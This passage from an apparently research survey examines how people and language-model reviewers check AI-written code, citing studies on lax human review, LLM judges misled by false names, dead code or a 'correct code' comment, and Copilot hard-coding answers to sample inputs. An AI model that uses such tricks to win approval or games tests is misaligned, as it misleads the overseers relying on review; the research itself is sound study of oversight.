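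Human preference ratings could also encourage code that looks thorough and tidy, with long names and plenty of comments. In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, ChatGPT had to invent its own function names, and its Python names averaged 17.6 characters, compared with 14.2 for the human programmers. The checking tool also found problems in 39% of ChatGPT's Python functions, compared with 55% of the human ones. Both results are consistent with an effect of preference ratings, but shorter functions have fewer places for a problem to appear, and the study didn't test a version of ChatGPT without preference training.

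### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes tests

Maintainers, the people who run a software project, can judge things that automatic measures miss. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues with tests that check whether a solution works. METR's main analysis excluded the 31 changes that had failed these tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

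The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for how strict or inconsistent reviewers are, METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

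Maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't work properly, it broke other code, or it was poorly written (for example, verbose or out of line with the project's conventions). METR's chart shows all three reasons but gives no counts. Its commentary describes a shift over time. Many of Claude 4 Opus's changes failed only on quality where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models. All of these models now have successors, so the figure of one half may be out of date.

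The models also couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as human programmers usually can, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The issues were small too, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes by agents.

METR's 2025 study gives counts, but for only four test-passing changes, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged by METR's own staff. None was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project:

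| Problem | Changes affected (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Too few tests | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Verbose, fragile, or hard to read or maintain | 2 |
| Doesn't do what it should | 1 |

Quality problems clearly outnumbered functional ones, but most of them wouldn't stop a reviewer from understanding the code. Both projects in the study were large and had strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted some of these changes.

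Public records of rejected changes are less informative, because maintainers often don't explain their decisions. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the discussions of 306 rejected fixes and found no clear reason for 151. Among the rest, the most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant or wanted, followed by poor implementation. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), style or formatting accounts for only 3.7% of rejections, but most of the rejected changes had received no feedback or had become inactive. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers contributions that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output, and they left no comment on most of these.

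Maintainers sometimes accept code with visible flaws. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-generated changes, including many that introduced new warnings from a checking tool, often while removing old ones.

Knowing that a model wrote the code can also affect reviewers' verdicts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents were less willing when the author was an AI and 21 were more willing. The changes were hypothetical, so the answers show distrust of the author, not a fault in the code. METR's maintainers didn't know who had written what, although they may sometimes have guessed.

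### What happens to the code after merging

If AI-written code were much harder to work with, programmers might rewrite it sooner. Studies disagree on whether they do, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers measure code survival. They followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 repositories, and analysed the data in 88 ways.

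Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unchanged for longer than human-written code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code. That number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce, once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

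An earlier study by Xia and Miller found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data and also found no significant difference in survival, but their result about bug fixes depended on how they decided which changes were fixes. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality. Code may go unchanged because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to edit it.

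*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a closer comparison, with no results published so far. Agents will tackle issues that human developers resolved before 2021, and the researchers will compare the complexity, duplication and maintainability of the two sets of solutions, and how they change from one release to the next.

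## How developers check AI-written code, and what they skip

Somebody has to accept AI-written code before it can last in a project or need rewriting. In laboratory studies, people check it because a researcher has asked them to find its faults. Records from real projects show how often people check the code and what comments they write, but seldom which faults they missed.

### Looking for bugs in Copilot's code

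In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) watched 28 people, mostly students, check and repair Java code from an early version of GitHub Copilot. The researchers had written prompts that led Copilot to make 12 typical mistakes across three small projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a program for managing a zoo. In the zoo program, for example, Copilot gave the lion feathers. Participants had 20 minutes for each project, and the researchers recorded their eye movements and what they did in the editor.

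Eleven participants said they first read all the code to understand it as a whole, and two described tracing it. Participants also ran the code about 7.5 times per task, sometimes after adding lines to print intermediate values. They used the debugger, which pauses a program for inspection, only about 2.4 times. They often looked back and forth between the code and its comments. The comments were mostly the prompts given to Copilot, so participants were probably comparing the code with the request.

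Eleven participants praised the code's style and readability, and some preferred it to human code. Others complained about repetition, such as nearly identical code for every calculator button. In the path-finding puzzle, Copilot had written `if` statements that returned hard-coded answers for the sample inputs. This code passes any test on the same samples, but it puzzled readers. One participant thought the numbers 1, 2 and 3 must have a special meaning, then realised that Copilot had copied them from the example.

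The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Eleven of the 14 they didn't tell never realised it. The informed group repaired 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the other group. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain with only 14 people in each group. Informed participants also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the material, averaging 254 seconds per task compared with 207. Both groups knew they were looking for faults, so knowing that the code came from a model seems to have helped in itself.

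It is less clear what the informed group did differently. Tang and colleagues conclude that these participants paid more attention to the prompts. But they also report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments in this group, which would mean the opposite.

Some participants asked Copilot for comments explaining its code. This could help with unfamiliar syntax, but a comment may describe what the code is meant to do rather than what it does, as the name `is_ordinary_century` did. The study didn't compare code with and without comments, or novices with experts, so it can't show whether comments or expertise affect which code people accept.

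False labels about who wrote code can change how people review it. Tang's team describes a 2020 experiment in which Bertram and colleagues labelled some patches (small fixes) as human-written, although automatic repair tools had produced them all. Participants divided their attention differently depending on the label. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants preferred the "human" patches, apparently for their readability and coding style. If so, how readable people find code depends partly on who they think wrote it.

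Yabesi's team showed 37 students six patches labelled as the work of a junior or senior programmer and as high or low priority. The labels changed where participants looked, and the high-priority label made them take longer and rate the code more highly. Neither label changed whether they accepted the patch. The paper also contains passages about a different experiment, in which participants had help from Copilot or a peer, so its details need some caution.

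### Fewer questions about agents' code

One of Tang's participants said that a human programmer can explain their ideas, but that nobody knows how Copilot arrived at its code. Reviewers in real projects ask fewer questions about agents' code than about human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 discussions attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. In 116,874 of them, a person reviewed human-written code, and in 6,519 a person reviewed an agent's code. The researchers sorted the comments with the language model GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample.

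| Comments by human reviewers | On human code | On agent code |
|---|---|---|
| First comments that seek to understand the change | 31% | 17% |
| Comments that ask a question of any kind | 43% | 23% |
| Comments that make a suggestion without asking a question or naming a weakness | 12% | 33% |

The first row covers questions about context, reasons or intent, such as why the author removed something. One worry is that reviewers try less hard to understand an agent's code, but the gap could have other explanations.

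The figures are shares of comments, so more comments of one kind lower the shares of the others. If reviewers ask 31 such questions in 100 comments on human code and 31 in 182 comments on a similar amount of agent code, the share falls from 31% to 17%, though the number of questions is the same. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' pull requests attract fewer comments than human ones.

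Reviewers may also see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. Plain suggestions rose from 12% to 33%, a sign that reviewers tend to instruct agents instead of consulting them. Agents' answers can also be unhelpful. In one discussion, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

Other reviewers may already know the answers, since the person who asks an agent for a change often reviews it and doesn't need to ask what it is for. Agents may also get simpler tasks or write longer explanations. Zhong and colleagues didn't match the human and agent changes by task, so their data can't separate these possibilities.

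The gap is therefore weak evidence that reviewers understand agents' code less well. The data also leave out reviewers who approved a change without commenting, whether they read it carefully or not at all. Even if reviewers have good reasons to ask fewer questions, they lose one way of catching bugs, because an author who has to explain a line may notice that it is wrong.

Logical defects made up 9% of reviewers' defect comments on agent code, compared with 16% on human code. Agents may make fewer logical mistakes, or reviewers may follow the logic of agent code less closely. Some of Tang's participants thought Copilot's mistakes were *more* often in the logic, which gives some support to the second explanation. But the difference in percentages is small, and impressions of an early Copilot may not apply to later agents.

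### Twice as many changes to review

Reviewers also have more code to get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

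| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

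Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but AI may not explain all of the rise. The main estimate of AI's effect, which compares each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months, is 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18% after a developer started using AI, but neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Whatever the cause, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, because the company's total grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The changes were also larger, and earlier experiments suggest that this makes bugs harder to find.

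People reviewed more pull requests in total but couldn't keep up with the increase. On the paper's rounded figures, about 11 in every 100 pull requests originally had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Those approvals don't show whether the reviewer read the code, since a good change may need no comment.

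The merge rate fell only slightly. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, also declined a little. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the results don't show that review still caught as many bugs.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. If a team merged the faulty leap-year function today into a program that handles only current dates, the function would give no wrong answer until 2400, and nobody would have a reason to revert it. A team that notices a bug may also fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer at this company grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones, but the revert rate doesn't count either kind of fix.

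The revert rate also fell because the number of changes grew faster than the number of reverts, which rose to 1.4 times its earlier level. When output is growing quickly, a larger share of changes are too recent for their bugs to have been found. He and colleagues add that developers may have used AI for safer changes.

The merge rate is even less informative, because it would stay high if reviewers became less strict. But automated reviewers may have caught bugs that people would otherwise have found. The number of bugs reaching users could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same without much effect on either rate.

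### Whether reviewers are becoming less careful

Some reviewers become more lenient towards agents over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over seven months in 2025, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone.

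Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers got into the habit of approving, partly because those whose approval rates rose the most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they were finding fewer problems. The main agents all received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so the reviewers' growing trust may have been justified.

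Agarwal and colleagues found a more reassuring trend in 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for human-written pull requests. Yu's result is compatible with this trend, because more changes can get a human review even as regular reviewers become easier to satisfy.

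How much review agents' code gets also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, on average across projects, the only human involved was the person who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests in which only the author took part. The person who invoked the agent is a separate reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool.

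Two other studies required a reviewer other than the contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers changes that people made with AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. The four studies give very different figures for human review:

| Study | Changes counted | Share without human review |
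|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All changes at one company | 11%, rising to 32% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged changes by agents | Over 50%, falling to about 12% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged changes by people using AI | 79%, counting only outside reviews and comments |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Changes with traceable AI use | Typically 8 points above the 20% for other changes |

In the last study, the gap between AI and other changes disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests the gap came from who was using AI as much as from the use of AI itself. The review rate for a group called "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but these people already worked with less review than most. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. Written feedback, measured in comments per thousand lines, fell for every kind of change, including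 those with no sign of AI.

### What practitioners think is happening

Most of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues is about opinions. They used language models to analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then diagrammed the causes and effects that practitioners described. The diagram's 67 links are practitioners' claims, not effects that the researchers measured. The sources include people selling review tools, and a language model may have written some of the texts.

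Many practitioners believe a heavier workload makes reviewers skim. The doubling of silent approvals at He's company is consistent with this, though it doesn't show how closely anyone read the code. Others complain that they have to reconstruct the purpose of code that no human planned, which may help explain why reviewers give agents instructions instead of asking questions. Practitioners also claim that people who distrust AI code read it more carefully and catch more bugs. This claim has the best experimental support of the three, since Tang's informed participants worked harder and repaired more.

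Polished code may also make reviewers less careful. One practitioner wrote that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". The faulty leap-year function with convincing names shows how this could happen. This claim seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who blame false approvals partly on code that is hard to read. Both could be right, since code can be easy to read but still hard to understand.

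None of the studies described here both varied the readability of AI-written code and counted the bugs reviewers caught. Tang's participants all saw the same code, and the studies of real projects had no list of the bugs in the code. These studies therefore can't show whether making an AI-written program more readable, or simplifying its logic, would have led reviewers to reject it.

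## Whether language-model reviewers are also hindered by hard-to-read code

Language models now do much of the reviewing as well as the writing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most pull requests had an automated AI review by April 2026. Experiments so far suggest that models, like people, have trouble with long or badly named code, even though models don't get tired or have a queue to clear. False names, misleading comments and irrelevant code all change their answers even when the program's behavior stays the same. But most of these experiments used models that now have successors, and the models had to judge the code by reading it, without running it.

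### Changing how a program looks but not what it does

To test a model reviewer, researchers rewrite a program without changing what it does, then compare the model's answers before and after. Here is the faulty leap-year function after such a rewrite:

```python
def count_weekdays(total):
    # Correct code
    spare = total * 7
    return total % 4 == 0 and total % 100 != 0
```

Nothing uses `spare`, and the function gives the same answer as before for every year, including the wrong answer for 2000. If a model usually rejects the original and usually approves this version, the difference must come from how the code looks.

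This test is harder to run on people, because someone who has judged one version will remember it when they see the other. Researchers have to show each version to different people, whose abilities vary. A model can judge each version with no memory of the other, and can do so thousands of times.

### Names borrowed from another program

In a September 2026 study, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed only the names that a piece of code defines for itself. They compared the original names with similar alternatives, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and with names borrowed from an unrelated program. The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The table shows how accuracy changed between the original and the borrowed names:

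| Model | Decide whether a description fits the code | Complete a function correctly | Choose between two descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.3% → 57.2% | 66.9% → 55.5% | 92.8% → 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.3% → 67.9% | 88.2% → 73.2% | 99.0% → 76.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% → 70.6% | 62.2% → 40.9% | 98.6% → 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% → 73.1% | 86.2% → 57.5% | 99.0% → 78.7% |

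Guessing would score 50% in the first and last columns. In the last, models chose between the correct description and that of the program that had supplied the names. Placeholders barely lowered scores on this task, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell to 81.4%. So the other three models could tell the descriptions apart without helpful names, but false names often led them to choose the wrong one. The developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study likewise did better with single letters than with the misleading `replaceChars`.

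The models also wrote one-sentence summaries of code. When the code had borrowed names, their summaries overlapped 23% to 32% less with a human-written description. The drop was 45% to 52% for four smaller models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, that the researchers had trained for the task. The fourth task was to find the code that fits a query. Two of the smaller models and an OpenAI search model scored 91 to 94 out of 100 with the original names and 37 to 47 with borrowed ones.

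A misleading function name can lead a model to write the wrong code. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly completed a partly written function that measures how far numbers lie from their average. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model instead wrote code to count odd and even numbers, although the line it had to continue still calculated an average.

Most of the lost accuracy in the first column came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o mini accepted 77% of them when the code had its original names and 39% when it had borrowed ones, but it still rejected 97% of the wrong descriptions. In a code review, that would mean more false alarms. However, the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen programs and were easy to reject. None of the tasks involved finding a bug, so the study can't show how often a false name would lead a model to approve buggy code.

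Warning the models about altered names, or telling them to replace the names with placeholders before answering, recovered only part of the loss in summaries. Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer clear. In a separate test, models had to identify the type of value a variable held, such as a number or a list. Changing the variable's name changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes improved it.

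Shen and colleagues caution against concluding that models and people understand code in fundamentally different ways. Names help people too, and misleading beacons can give them a false first impression. Professional developers also use documentation, browsers and other tools, which the experiment withheld from the models. The borrowed names were a stress test, so the drops in accuracy don't show how often models fail in real projects.

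### Finding the same fault after a rewrite

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a task closer to code review. They planted one-line faults in 1,307 Java and Python programs, such as a loop that stops one step early. Given a program and a description of what the program should do, each model had to identify the faulty line. Whenever a model found the fault, the researchers rewrote the code around it and asked the same model again.

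When researchers altered programs in which the models had already found a fault, the models missed that fault in 78% of second attempts. They found 29% of the faults again after the researchers added misleading variable names, 26% after misleading comments, and 20% after dead code, which never runs or has no effect. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a fault in a chess puzzle program but blamed a harmless line after the researchers added a misleading comment and misleading names.

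The 78% probably overstates the effect of rewriting. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one that finds each fault half the time would, on a second run, miss half the faults it had found before, even if the programs hadn't changed. The reported results don't include a second run on the unchanged programs. The scoring also depended on line numbers, so a model that recognised the fault but miscounted the lines may have been marked wrong.

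Varying the amount of rewriting gives better evidence. In Python, models found 43% of the faults again after the researchers applied one change of a given kind, and 29% after eight. Chance misses on a second look would have lowered both figures equally, so they can't explain the decline, although miscounting might explain part of it.

A fault's position also mattered. Of the faults that models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. In the experiment on file order, people were also better at finding one of the two bugs when it came first, but fatigue can't explain the pattern in models.

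Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study. Before any rewriting, it found between 32% and 59% of the Python faults, depending on the type, and between 32% and 83% of the Java ones. These rates leave out faults that none of the ten models found. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved on earlier ones by only 1% to 2%. Current review systems may still do considerably better, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has successors and the researchers used one simple prompt. An agent that runs the program will get the same output whatever the names in the code are, but it still has to choose inputs that reveal the fault and recognise a wrong answer.

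### Comments that make a judge more lenient

Developers also use language models as judges, which decide whether a program is correct when there are too few tests. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six such judges on human solutions to beginner programming problems. For each of five languages, they collected 200 correct and 200 wrong programs and removed the comments. They then added a comment or an unused function, or replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters. These are the false approval rates for four of the judges on the wrong Python programs:

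| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 19% | 17% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49% | 48% | 35% | 42% |
| Random variable names | 45% | 48% | 31% | 18% |
| One unused function | 33% | 43% | 20% | 17% |
| Comments describing a different task | 18% | 24% | 15% | 7% |

The comment "correct code" made every judge more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. GPT-4o's approval rate for correct programs rose from 85% to 92%, while its false approval rate rose by 12 percentage points. Because these changes partly offset each other, its overall accuracy fell by only about two points. Comments describing a different task reduced false approvals but also led the judges to reject many more correct programs.

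Random names make code harder for people to read, but they made these judges more likely to approve it. In further tests on Gemini, longer random names led to more approvals, as did extra unused functions. Adding eight such functions raised Gemini's false approval rate from 37% to 53%. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. They also note that other research has found a general preference for longer text, and their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

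Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging roughly halved the average effect of these changes on wrong programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points. But Gemini's accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from 72% to 67%.

The wording around the code can also affect model judges. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a programming task, and changed only the instructions. Adding distracting text cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63% when it compared answers to a test-writing task. Cues that favoured one answer raised accuracy if that answer was right and lowered it if it was wrong. A team comparing two AI reviewers could therefore get a different winner by rewording the prompt.

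### CriticGPT

To improve AI review, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, specifically to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training. Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and explained each one. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those ratings for RLHF. Because the contractors knew about a real bug in the code, they could check whether each critique had found it.

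In the paper's illustration, a contractor alters a Python function that should return `n` separate empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The Python expression `[[]] * n` is short and easy to read, but it repeats one list `n` times, so adding an item to the first list also adds it to all the others. The correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, looks slightly more complicated. Catching this bug depends more on knowing how Python repeats lists than on the code's readability.

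CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing the same kind of code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. According to McAleese and colleagues, the contractors found fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and sometimes because they didn't know a particular library.

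When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters also preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But a person had already noticed each of those mistakes, so they may be easier to find than the bugs that usually get past reviewers.

CriticGPT also invented problems more often than people did. Most of the code was short, and the researchers didn't investigate bugs spread across many lines or test whether rewriting the programs would change CriticGPT's findings. The results show that a model could outperform paid reviewers in 2024, but they don't show whether hard-to-read code hindered it.

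Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's but included fewer invented problems. They kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own.

### People who start from an automated review

Tufano and colleagues saw a similar pattern among developers who started from GPT-4's review and concentrated on the places it had flagged. The researchers compared these reviews with ones written from scratch, and with ones that started from a complete list of the planted problems, which they had written but presented as automated. There were 24 reviews of each kind:

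| | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews finished at 50%, the same as those who started without one. The first group would have reached about 71% if they had kept all the problems GPT-4 found and caught half of the rest. Some of the problems GPT-4 missed may have been hard for people too, but others were serious and specific, such as a line that used base 8 to convert numbers to hexadecimal, which is base 16.

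The sample was small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

Pointing reviewers to a problem can help. Tufano's team cites an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without earlier reviewers' comments. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

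Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after a person has finished their own, although they didn't test this order. This order could be especially useful when a false name or comment has misled the model, because the automated review would then give the person no reason to look at the faulty line.

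## Essential and accidental complexity: how far correct code can be made reviewable

Clearer names, less nesting and smaller changes can make a program easier to review, but they can't simplify the problem it solves. Frederick Brooks (not the Brooks who described beacons) made this distinction in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, borrowing the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in the nature of software, and accidental ones come from how people currently produce it. "Accidental" here means incidental, not unintended. In a single program, essential complexity comes from the problem and remains in every correct solution, while someone could remove accidental complexity without changing what the program does.

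### Brooks and his critics

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks describes the essence of a program as a set of interlocking concepts, such as its data and algorithms, which stay the same however a programmer represents them. He thought the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing those concepts, not expressing them in a programming language.

This limits what better tools can achieve. If a share *a* of the work is accidental, removing all of it speeds up the work by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Removing half the work doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires at least nine tenths of the work to be accidental. Brooks doubted that the share was still that high. Likewise, if a reviewer spends half their time deciphering poorly written code, writing it perfectly can at best halve the review time.

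Moseley and Marks (2006), in *Out of the Tar Pit*, accept the distinction but deny that most of the remaining complexity is essential. They count complexity as essential only if it is inherent in the problem as users see it, and call the rest accidental, including any that programmers add to make a program fast or to work around a poor language. They blame mutable state (values that change while a program runs) most, followed by control flow and the volume of code.

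Other critics question the distinction itself. Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, argues that nobody can calculate Brooks's limit, because it depends partly on problems that current tools make too laborious to attempt. Mark Seemann, in *How does software development relate to reality?* (2020), disputes that business processes contain essential complexity. He points out that before computers, firms ran on written and unwritten rules, and people improvised when something unexpected happened. A program needs a rule for those cases too, and until somebody makes one up, a reviewer has nothing to check that part of the code against.

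A reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, only to know which difficulties in the program at hand would survive a rewrite.

### Three calendar rules in every version

Every correct leap-year function has to follow the same three calendar rules, for years divisible by 4, by 100 and by 400. This one uses mutable state:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    leap = False
    if year % 4 == 0:
        leap = True
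    if year % 100 == 0:
        leap = False
    if year % 400 == 0:
        leap = True
    return leap
```

For the year 2000, `leap` becomes True, then False, then True again. Swapping the last two conditions would give the wrong answer. The single-expression version avoids the changing variable, but the reader has to work out how `and`, `or` and the brackets combine. Another correct version uses different numbers:

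```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 25 != 0 or year % 16 == 0)
```

This works because a number divisible by both 4 and 25 is divisible by 100, and a number divisible by both 16 and 25 is divisible by 400. A reviewer who looks for the number 400 might reject the code by mistake.

Falk Hüffner published a much stranger version in *A leap year check in three instructions* (2025). Here it is in Python:

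```python
def is_leap(year):
    return ((year * 1073750999) & 3221352463) <= 126976
```

The `&` compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. The function is correct for every year from 0 to 102,499. It has the lowest possible scores on both metrics, 1 for cyclomatic complexity and 0 for Cognitive Complexity, but almost nobody could tell from reading it that it has anything to do with leap years.

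| Correct version | What the reader must work out besides the calendar rules |
|---|---|
| Nested `if` statements | Which answer belongs to which condition |
| Changing variable | Why the conditions come in that order |
| Single expression | How `and`, `or` and the brackets combine |
| Division by 25 and 16 | Why these numbers can replace 100 and 400 |
| Multiplication | Why the formula works at all |

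All five versions depend on the same three rules. A reviewer has to know or look up those rules, however clear the code is. But the rules fit in a sentence, so essential complexity isn't necessarily hard to review. In the last version, nearly all the difficulty is accidental.

By Moseley and Marks's definition, the leap-year formula's complexity is accidental even if the programmer needed its speed, because users only asked which years are leap years. Removing accidental complexity can therefore make code slower. A team that doesn't need the speed can replace the formula with three plain conditions. Otherwise, it has to find another way to check the code.

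### Short code that needs a proof

A reviewer can check Hüffner's function by following a proof. Roughly, the multiplication spreads the three rules across different binary digits of a large number. Two digits show whether the year is divisible by 4, another five identify century years, and the last four show whether a century year is divisible by 400. Proving this for every year in the range takes some careful arithmetic that doesn't appear in the code.

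The other way is to run the function and a plain version on all 102,500 years and compare the answers, which takes a computer less than a second. The reviewer then only has to read the plain version and the code that makes the comparison. Checking a smaller sample would be less safe. Although the calendar repeats every 400 years, testing only 400 consecutive years could miss that the function wrongly classifies 102,500 as a leap year.

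Many functions have too many possible inputs to test every one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible input pairs. If the code is also too intricate to check by reading, testing can raise a reviewer's confidence, but only a proof can cover every case.

### Code from a stronger author

A reviewer may also be less able than the author. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI argued that if a future model wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, people couldn't reliably judge whether it was safe or did what the user wanted. Their experiments tested an analogy to this problem, in which strong models learned from weaker models' labels and usually outperformed them. Nobody reviewed any code, so the experiments don't measure how badly people would do.

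Their example combines two problems: the code is complicated, and there is a lot of it. A more capable model doesn't have to write complicated code. A model that can prove Hüffner's formula correct can also write the three plain conditions, and a team that ships those doesn't have to review the formula. Teams can ask for plain code or train models to write it, although such training may reduce accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax.

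The harder case is when a model's complicated code comes with the claim that nothing simpler would be fast enough. A weaker reviewer may not find a simpler program that disproves this claim, but can at least ask for the plainest correct version and measure how much slower it is.

Clear writing helps less when the difficulty is the code's length. Reviewers spent 3 to 7 seconds a line on the large jEdit changes and still missed most of the defects. At that rate, one person would need between 100 and 240 eight-hour days to review a million lines. Removing unnecessary lines would help, but removing 44% of the code, the share measured as verbose in *SlopCodeBench*, would still leave 560,000 lines.

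### Splitting a program into checkable parts

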